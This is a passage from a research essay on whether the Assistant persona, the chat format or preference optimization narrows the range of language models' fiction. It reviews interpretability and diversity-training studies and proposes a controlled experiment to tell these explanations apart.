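Lu and colleagues also tracked the models' position on the axis during conversations. When they sorted users' messages by the position of the reply, requests for a specific authorial voice, such as one for a passage to be "rougher, more ironic", were among those that moved the model away from the Assistant. This seems to conflict with another of their results, that the models on average stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about writing.

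The users' requests probably explain the difference. For each chat model, a language model played the user in 100 writing conversations, based on five descriptions of a person with twenty topics each. The one description that Lu and colleagues print is of a magazine editor who wants synonyms, shorter sentences and a check for clarity. Messages about editing and refinement were among those that kept the model near the Assistant. If nine requests in a conversation are for editing and one is for an ironic voice, the average will mostly reflect the editing.

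Each reply's position on the axis also depended mainly on the user's latest message, whose meaning predicted 53% to 77% of the variance. A chat model could therefore move away from the Assistant persona for one ironic paragraph and return to it when the user asks for a shorter version. In the writing conversations, Llama hardly drifted, but Gemma drifted somewhat. Lu and colleagues think this was probably because users asked for particular creative voices.

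This suggests that the Assistant persona's influence on fiction depends on the request. "Make this paragraph shorter" keeps the model near the Assistant, while "tell this as a bitter old inspector" probably moves it away. A plain "Write a story" could do either, and Lu and colleagues don't report it separately. It deserves its own test because it produced so many stories about lighthouse keepers.

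Distance from the Assistant could also mean either that the Assistant has stopped writing or that it is still writing while imitating someone else. The activations will reflect the ironic prose in both cases. *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent harm, raises the same difficulty. It notes that a model may play the Assistant, which in turn plays another character, and that a direction researchers find in the assistant's turn could belong to the model, the Assistant or whoever is speaking there. The Assistant Axis has this problem because Lu and colleagues built it from chat models playing roles on request. To tell whether the Assistant is imitating someone or has stopped writing, researchers need to know whether anything specific to the Assistant remains active while another character speaks.

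### Features that the Assistant shares with other speakers

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for such remnants in Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of directions, only a few of which it may use at a time. For an activation $h$, it finds

$$h \approx b + \sum_f a_f\, d_f,$$

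where $b$ is a constant, $d_f$ is a learned direction, and $a_f$ is the strength of that direction, which is zero for most directions at any given token. Each direction and its strength together make up a feature. A feature often corresponds to something recognizable, such as dogs, formal language or an offer of help. Danilov and colleagues used autoencoders with about 65,000 features each, at an early, a middle and a late layer.

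The study compared three kinds of writing. In the first, the model answered emotional messages as the Assistant. In the second, it answered similar messages as one of four personas (a janitor at a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy). In the third, it wrote a story in which a character expresses an emotion. The study used 42,500 samples in total, each with a 50-token output.

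The researchers recorded the features active at the markers just before the model's output and at the words "you" and "I". They kept features that were common in at least one kind of writing but not equally common in every kind, and that didn't depend on the exact wording of the prompt. This left 108 features at the early layer, 225 at the middle and 196 at the late. To find out what each feature did, they strengthened and weakened it while the model wrote, had another language model describe the change, and checked the descriptions by hand.

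They then counted a feature as present in a kind of writing if its average activation there was at least half of its highest average across the three kinds. They repeated the analysis on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, with independently trained autoencoders. The next table shows how many features each pair of kinds shared.

| | Gemma, early | Gemma, middle | Gemma, late | Llama, early | Llama, middle | Llama, late |
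|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and role play | 30 | 44 | 24 | 45 | 27 | 34 |
| Assistant and story | 1 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In Gemma, role play and story shared 7, 14 and 7 features, so role play lies between story and the Assistant, but much closer to the Assistant.

Some of the shared features are specific to the Assistant. One makes the model comfort users and validate their feelings. It was active in at least 99.5% of the replies by the Assistant and by each of the four personas. Another represents being Gemma, a language model made by Google. It was active in 28% of the dog's replies and 68% of the robot's. Neither feature was active in any of the stories.

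The personas become more distinct in later layers, as features for their tone and subject matter appear. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) finds a similar pattern in eight models, though it studied political viewpoints. Its personas differ by about halfway through the network, and the differences then grow. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) hypothesizes that personas share most of their machinery and that persona directions only adjust how it works, which would explain this pattern.

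*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that prompting a model to play a historical figure hardly changes which statements it internally represents as true, even when its answers fit the role. More intensive character training did begin to change these representations. The finding concerns beliefs rather than style, but it fits the idea that a prompted character leaves much of the underlying Assistant unchanged.

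### Role play supports the persona claim more than narration does

Together, these results support the persona claim for role play. If a user tells a chat model "You are a retired harbour inspector" and asks about the ferry, the Assistant's habits probably still shape the answer. The inspector might show unusual concern for the user's feelings or offer to help with anything else. Defenders of the persona claim have said that the Assistant is only imitating such characters, and the shared features are evidence for this.

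The same results weaken the claim when it is applied to narrated fiction. The argument that the Assistant writes every story assumes that whatever appears in the assistant's turn is in some sense the Assistant's speech. In these two models, the features for the Assistant's identity and helpful manner were almost entirely inactive while story characters spoke. The inspector in a story may therefore be further from the Assistant than the inspector in a role-played conversation, even if both prompts describe him in the same words. Many persona experiments combine role-play and narration by giving the model a personality and then asking it for a story. Danilov and colleagues didn't test that combination.

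Two other features show more clearly what happens when a story begins. Danilov and colleagues call the state associated with them Immersive Simulation Mode. One of these features was active in every story and in nearly every reply by the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 4% of the Assistant's replies. It was active in 45% of the replies by the teacher, the persona whose style was most like the Assistant's.

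When the researchers suppressed these features, stories became simpler and often began with an introduction such as "Okay, here's a short story". Danilov and colleagues describe the result as the Assistant trying to write a story instead of the model generating one from within. This resembles the account in which the Assistant is always the narrator and only plays the character, but the researchers had to interfere with the network to produce it. When the features are active, as they normally are, the Assistant seems to withdraw from the narration. The researchers also found no feature that imposed the Assistant's style without changing the text in other ways.

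One feature, active in every story but in neither of the other kinds of writing, complicates this conclusion. Strengthening it made the model describe how to write the story instead of writing it. Danilov and colleagues class it among the features that summon the Assistant. Perhaps the Assistant plans the story and then gives way to a narrator, much as Joan Petrie decides what her inspector will leave out before he speaks. If so, we could infer little about who the author is from the absence of the Assistant's features in the characters' speech.

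### How much the feature counts can show

The design of the experiment also favours the main result. The Assistant and the personas replied to users expressing strong emotion, and in two thirds of cases to the same message. The stories were responses to requests for a story. A feature for comforting the user would be active in the Assistant's and personas' replies but inactive in the stories, where nobody needs comfort. Some of the features that the Assistant shares with the personas may therefore reflect the situation rather than the speaker. A better comparison would have the inspector reply to a distressed user, tell that user a story, and appear as the narrator of a story the user had asked for.

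The other problem is the filter that removed features common to everything. Danilov and colleagues calculated how evenly each feature was spread over six categories, namely the Assistant, the four personas and the stories. If $p_i$ is category $i$'s share of the feature's activity, the measure is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i,$$

and they discarded any feature with a value above 0.95. Consider a feature that is always active for the Assistant and all four personas. If it is never active in stories, $H$ is $\ln 5/\ln 6$, or about 0.90, and the feature stays. If it is active in more than about 17% of stories, $H$ exceeds 0.95 and the feature goes.

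So the filter kept features that the Assistant shared with every persona but not with stories, and removed those it shared with both the personas and the stories. It would therefore have removed an authorial habit that ran through everything the model wrote, such as explaining each gesture. The filter doesn't account for the whole result, since it would have kept features that the Assistant shared with stories alone, and there were very few of those. But it may make the gap in the table look wider than it is. The check on Llama used the same messages and the same filter, so it has both problems too.

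The experiment was also small. Gemma 3 4B is tiny compared with the leading models, and 50 tokens are enough for only two or three sentences, too few to include a consoling last paragraph, where an author's habits might be easiest to see. Danilov and colleagues classed only fifteen of Gemma's features as bringing out the Assistant or its traits, and just two of those were at the late layer. Suppressing another eleven features, including the two immersion features, had a similar effect. The evidence gives reason to doubt that story characters are simply the conversational Assistant playing a role, but it is too limited to show that the Assistant has no part in the writing.

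The method gives even less evidence about range, because it finds what stories have in common and largely misses how they differ. To pass the filters, a feature had to be active in at least 40% of the samples at the markers, or 60% at the words "you" and "I". If one story in ten had a bitter narrator and another one in ten had a childish narrator, the features for bitterness and childishness would both be too rare to pass.

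Researchers could combine these tools with measures of style. They could ask a chat model for several hundred stories on one subject, record each story's position on the Assistant Axis, and compare how much style varies among the stories nearest to the Assistant and among those furthest from it. If the persona claim is right, the distant stories should vary more. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that chat models can recognize their own writing from a sentence or two, and attributes this to their recognizing the Assistant. Researchers could also test whether a model still recognizes the girl's story as its own, which would help show how much of the Assistant's manner remains in her voice.

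The best hint about range so far comes from a few stories printed by Danilov and colleagues. They asked Gemma for a story about the last robot on an abandoned space station. In the ordinary version, a third-person narrator told the story. When they strengthened one of the two immersion features, the robot told it, and when they suppressed that feature, the Assistant introduced it. The robot was called Unit 734 in all three versions. The version with the feature suppressed opens with "The dust motes danced", which is also how the model began a scene in a fantasy library when the researchers strengthened the other immersion feature. These are only a handful of outputs from a small model, but the same details recurred while the narrator and the Assistant's presence changed, as the optimization claim would predict.

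## Experiments that change the training objective, the data or the character

If training narrows a model's fiction by concentrating it on a few favoured stories, changing the training objective should widen the range, even with the same character and format. If the Assistant is the cause, changing the character should have a larger effect. Researchers have changed the training objective, the stories in the training data and the Assistant's character, but mostly in separate experiments.

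### Giving unusual stories more weight

Ordinary DPO gives every pair of stories the same weight. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, gave more weight to pairs in which the better story was unlike the other stories for the same prompt. For a prompt $x$, a preferred story $y_w$ and a less popular story $y_l$, their loss is the average over all pairs of

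$$-\,\delta_w \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model it started from, $\beta$ controls how close it stays to that model, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The new term, $\delta_w$, is the deviation of the preferred story, which is its average distance from the other stories for its prompt, rescaled so that the most typical story gets 0 and the average is 1. If every $\delta_w$ is set to 1, the formula is ordinary DPO.

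Suppose four people write ferry stories for the same prompt, and each story's average distance from the other three is 0.30, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.50. The rescaled weights are 0, 0, 0.8 and 3.2. The model learns nothing from a pair won by either of the two most typical stories, and a pair won by the oddest story counts four times as much as a pair won by the next oddest.

The training data were 421,330 stories that Reddit users posted to WritingPrompts. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counted as the better one. At least half of the prompts had only two stories. Two stories are always equally far from each other, so the new loss is the same as the old one for those prompts, and any gain in variety must come from prompts with more than two stories.

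Chung and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, measuring deviation by meaning, by style or by both. Weighting by meaning made the stories more varied in meaning than ordinary DPO, and weighting by style made them more varied in style. With both, the Llama model's stories were close to the human stories in variety of meaning and slightly less varied in style. The loss of quality, measured by a model that predicts upvotes, was small. Two of the weighted DPO models scored lower than ordinary DPO, and the others scored about the same or higher.

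Five of the researchers also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They judged the stories from the Llama model with both weights more diverse than those from ordinary DPO in 62% of comparisons and less diverse in 26%. They judged them more diverse than GPT-4o's in every comparison. When compared with ordinary DPO, the model with both weights had the best story in 50% of comparisons and ordinary DPO had it in 34%, a difference that could be due to chance.

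Both models learned from the same stories and started from the same weights, so the comparison with ordinary DPO shows that the objective alone can change how varied a model's stories are, as the optimization claim predicts. But both were base models that Chung and colleagues had first fine-tuned on the Reddit stories, and neither had been trained as an assistant. Even with ordinary DPO, their stories were more varied than those of the commercial chat models. The researchers suggest that the range of stories for each prompt in their data may explain this. Another possible explanation, which would fit the persona claim, is that nobody had taught these models to be a single character.

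The evidence about style is also weaker than it looks. The researchers used the same style embedding, by Wegmann and colleagues, to weight the training stories and to score the results, so a model might improve on that measure without readers hearing more voices. The human judges couldn't settle this, because they read summaries instead of the stories. Some of the variety may also come from stories drifting away from the prompt. For a prompt in which someone comforts a frightened new king, one of the weighted model's four stories is about a child who goes diving and discovers that the family hunts marine spirits.

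### Choosing different pairs for a finished chat model

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which already had the Assistant persona. They kept the DPO loss but changed how they chose the preference pairs. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Their method, DivPO, pairs the most unusual of the good answers with the most typical of the bad ones. An answer counts as good if its score is within a set percentage of the score range from the top, and as bad if it is within the same percentage from the bottom.

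DivPO is meant to correct a weakness in reward training. If several stories earn the same reward, a model trained only to maximize reward can score just as well by always writing one of them. The table shows results for two settings of DivPO. The story columns count the distinct words across 16 outputs for one title, and the last columns cover 32 answers to each of AlpacaEval's general requests.

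| | Words, keyword lists | Reward | Words, stories | Reward | Words, general answers | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 47.8 | 0.118 | 766 | 0.161 | 1,393 | 23.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | 31.1 | 0.176 | 708 | 0.164 | 995 | 41.3% |
| DivPO, 30% of the range | 54.3 | 0.165 | 814 | 0.160 | 1,327 | 41.7% |
| DivPO, 50% of the range | 72.1 | 0.145 | 921 | 0.153 | 1,910 | 31.3% |

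The paper's main figure for fiction, a 74.6% increase in story diversity over DPO, refers to keyword lists, for which a model named five words that might appear in a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original chat model write full stories from each model's keywords. In those stories, the gain over DPO was 15%, with reward about 2% lower. Because the same unchanged model wrote all the prose, the result shows that more varied keywords lead to stories with more varied words, but not whether DivPO changes a model's voice.

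The general requests are a better test of the objective, though they aren't fiction. The 30% version of DivPO used a third more distinct words than ordinary DPO and won about as often. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues) shows that common diversity measures and reward models push models toward shorter outputs, while a simple count of distinct words tends to favour longer ones. The DivPO answers were only 4% longer than the DPO answers, which is too little to explain the gap. It is less certain that ordinary DPO reduced diversity relative to the original model, because its answers were 28% shorter.

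DivPO started from a chat model, and changing how the preference pairs were chosen was enough to avoid much of the narrowing. This is good evidence that the objective matters even when a model already has an Assistant character. It doesn't rule out a role for the Assistant, because DivPO may change which character the model writes as. The version in the table counts an answer as unusual if the model gave it a low probability. Such an answer could be a rare one from the Assistant or one from another character. Tracking the model's position on the Assistant Axis during training would help distinguish the two.

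A broader training objective may also leave an author's habits unchanged. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories' emotional arcs and types of opening still became uniform after training designed to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively suggests that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. Emotional arc and opening type are closer to what Joan Petrie's two narrators share than to what separates them. An objective that rewards distance between embeddings can increase variety only in features the embeddings capture, so a model could satisfy it by varying subjects and narrators while still ending every story in consolation.

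*Creative Priming* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning reward that multiplies an answer's quality by its diversity and, optionally, by its distance from a set of reference answers. A polished but commonplace story therefore gets a low reward, as does an original but incoherent one. The same limit applies here, because the distances also come from embeddings.

### Changing what the model reads

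Some projects change the training text as well as the objective. For example, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues pretraining a base model on creative writing and then applies RL. This may be a sensible way to build a better writer, but a gain from the full procedure wouldn't show which change caused it.

Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, fine-tuned chat models to insert a special marker partway through an answer, after which they write more loosely, more like a base model. Human judges rated the resulting stories more creative than the original chat model's in 70.3% of cases. So although the markers in a chat template seem to narrow a model's range, a marker can also widen it.

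Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, tested literary voice more directly. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading creative writing programmes, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Three language models did the same task, first from a prompt with examples and then after fine-tuning on an author's complete works. The 28 writers and 131 lay readers compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which.

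The expert judges preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time when the models were only prompted, but preferred the machine's 62% of the time after fine-tuning. So prompting a chat model, even with examples, didn't bring out the best prose its network can produce. Part of the gain might come from memory, since one task was to write a particular passage from Ottessa Moshfegh's novel *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, and a model trained on that passage could have recalled some of it.

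Both the persona claim and the optimization claim can explain this reversal, because fine-tuning changed the weights, the data and probably the character at the same time. If the persona claim is right, prompting made the Assistant imitate Moshfegh, while fine-tuning made the model take on the character of an author who writes like her. If the optimization claim is right, training on the novels raised the probability of phrases that earlier preference training had suppressed.

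It also isn't clear whether such training replaces the Assistant or adds another voice. Suppose researchers fine-tuned a chat model on Petrie's complete works, then asked it for a story and for advice about a tax form, without mentioning her. If her voice had replaced the Assistant's, her habit of leaving things unsaid should appear in the story and perhaps even in the advice. If the model had only gained an extra voice, it might write about Elias and his lighthouse again. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's task always named an author to imitate, so its results can't show which of these happens.

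They also did not measure each model's range. Fifty models tuned on fifty authors will have many voices between them, but each might be as repetitive as the Assistant. To write like Petrie, a model would have to produce both the harbour inspector and the nine-year-old girl. If it had learned only Petrie's most common sentences, it might give every narrator the inspector's manner and still impress a judge who read one passage at a time.

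The lay readers preferred the machine's writing both before and after fine-tuning. They mostly explained their choices by flow, organization and clarity, while the experts paid more attention to narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The lay readers' taste for clear, flowing prose supports the mechanism behind the optimization claim, as does the preference for pleasant poems among West and Potts's annotators. However, the study didn't train any model on the readers' choices.

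A chat model may not need separate training to imitate each author. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LiteraryBigFive*, place authors in a space with five dimensions: classicism, ornateness, narrativity, emotionality and analyticity. They locate an author from a few passages and steer a chat model toward that point as it rewrites a neutral text. They found a direction for each dimension by comparing passages from classic books with plain versions that GPT-4 had written. All five directions share a large component, which they interpret as expressiveness. Because a chat model wrote the plain versions, some of that component might instead reflect how much the passages differ from chat-model prose. Either way, the chat model they steered still had directions that distinguish authors' styles.

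### Training a different Assistant

Developers can also change the character directly. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small chat models eleven new personas, including a sarcastic, a remorseful and a poetic assistant. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as a promise to find humour in serious subjects. A larger model then answered a set of prompts in character, and they used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. Finally, they had the smaller model write 12,000 reflections and conversations with itself in the new character, and trained it on them.

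The training changed the models' character substantially. The researchers had each model choose between pairs of traits from a list of about 150, and ranked the traits by how often its answers expressed them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before the training to 0.87 after. Models from different companies can therefore develop much the same character if their developers aim for the same description. This makes it more plausible that a shared Assistant character contributes to the similarity of their stories.

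Maiya and colleagues tested the models' preferences, coherence, general abilities and how well they stayed in character under pressure. They didn't test fiction, but their printed examples show a change of manner in ordinary answers. Asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model simply refuses, while the poetic version declines with a comparison to rivers carving stone and "a delicate dance between power and grace". The same stock dance image appeared when Lu and colleagues steered Llama away from the Assistant. One reply proves little, but a model given a new character can evidently still use familiar phrases.

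They also noticed that the models wrote far more diverse prose in conversations with themselves than in their written reflections. The character was the same in both, so its range seems to depend on the task. This is an incidental observation rather than a measurement, but a character's essays and stories would be worth comparing in the same way.

Commercial practice is harder to study. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open version, says in his lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* that character training was still largely unexplored in the public literature in mid-2026. He describes it as ordinary post-training aimed at the language a model uses, which includes removing stock phrases such as "Certainly" from the data. If a company improved its model's fiction this way, it would have changed the character and the favoured outputs together, so outsiders couldn't tell which change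 had helped.

A direct test would be simple to add to the open version. Researchers could ask the original model and all eleven variants for stories about the same subject and measure how much the style varies within each persona. If the Assistant's character limits its stories, some personas should have more range than others. If style varies little within every persona, that would favour the optimization claim, as it would with persona prompts.

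### Stories that change the Assistant

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reverses the usual question and examines how writing stories affects the Assistant. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on thousands of chats in which the user asked for a short story and the Assistant replied with a scene between two human characters. They then tested the Assistant in ordinary conversations.

In one experiment, some training stories had a helpful character and others had a dismissive one. When told not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. A second set of stories swapped the two topics. After training, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The pattern reversed when a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive. The paper calls this the affinity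 effect, meaning that a persona takes on traits from characters who resemble it.

The model distinguished between the characters and connected one of them to the Assistant, which complicates the idea that the Assistant is the speaker of everything in its turn. If the model had treated each story simply as the Assistant's own speech, both habits should have transferred about equally. A base model trained on the same stories as plain documents behaved in much the same way, so the result doesn't depend on the chat template.

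A model could also pick up traits from narration. In another experiment, a character gave good advice about spreadsheets, while the narrator's descriptions of the character's body language suggested that the character disliked them. After training on such stories, Kimi chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional one 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the character seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

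*Story Imprinting* measures how story characters influence the Assistant, while the persona claim is about how the Assistant influences the stories it writes. All the tests were chats, and in the main test of affinity the researchers discarded the rare replies that turned into narrative prose. In the version closest to a test of voice, the characters habitually talked like pirates or in Shakespearean English. The affinity effect appeared there too, so a manner of speaking can pass from a character to the Assistant.

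If affinity also works in reverse, training the Assistant should affect some narrators more than others. A kind, articulate narrator would pick up more of its manner than the harbour inspector, who is curt and defensive. Researchers could test this by teaching a model a harmless stylistic habit in its practical answers, such as ending paragraphs with a short question, and then counting how often the habit appears in stories told by each kind of narrator. In the paper, a model wrote the dialogue first and then added the narration. Researchers could use the same method to keep the events fixed and change only how the narrator tells them.

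### An experiment that could separate the claims

None of these studies varies the character and the format independently while holding the stories and the objective constant. Such an experiment would need to train four versions of one base model on the same assistant answers to practical questions, the same human stories and the same preference pairs, with the same loss.

The researchers would credit every story to the Assistant who answers the questions in two versions, and to its human author in the other two. In each pair, one version would use role markers to label the Assistant or the author, and the other would name the writer in a plain-text sentence. Each model would then write several hundred stories on one subject in the format it had learned.

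The claims predict different results for the range of stories under a single writer's name.

| | Format claim | Persona claim | Optimization claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Assistant, role markers | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| One Assistant, plain text | Wide | Narrow | Narrow |
| Many authors, role markers | Narrow | Wide, as each author keeps a normal range | Narrow, with each author as repetitive as the Assistant |
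| Many authors, plain text | Wide | Wide, for the same reason | Narrow, for the same reason |

Ordinary chat models belong in the top row, where all the claims lead to the same prediction. As with persona prompts, researchers would have to measure each writer's range separately, and readers would have to judge whether the writers had kept their own habits or begun to share one.

The narrowing could well have several causes. In an invented example, the base model's style variance when it continues stories by one author is set to 1, and the four versions score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, in the order of the table. Removing the markers adds 0.1 however the stories are credited, and crediting them to many authors adds 0.3 in either format. The version with many authors and plain text still falls 0.2 short of the base model, and that loss would come from the objective and the data.

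A weakness of this design is that an Assistant credited with thousands of human stories might learn to be a versatile writer. The persona claim would then seem to fail for a reason that doesn't apply to real chat models. Keeping the stories to a small share of the training data would reduce this problem, because the Assistant's manner would come mostly from its practical answers.

Existing studies cover parts of the experiment. Yun and colleagues' tuning without role markers resembles the two Assistant versions, but stops before preference optimization. The RL-Zero models were trained without assistant dialogues, but also without a reward for fiction. Chung and colleagues' models come closest to the many-author versions, but their study didn't use authors' names or include an Assistant for comparison.

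Training each version a second time with the weighted loss would test the objective directly. If the optimization claim is right, all four should gain range. Under the persona claim, the versions with many authors should gain little, because they would have lost little to begin with. Chung and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on six graphics processors, so a well-equipped university laboratory should be able to train all eight versions.
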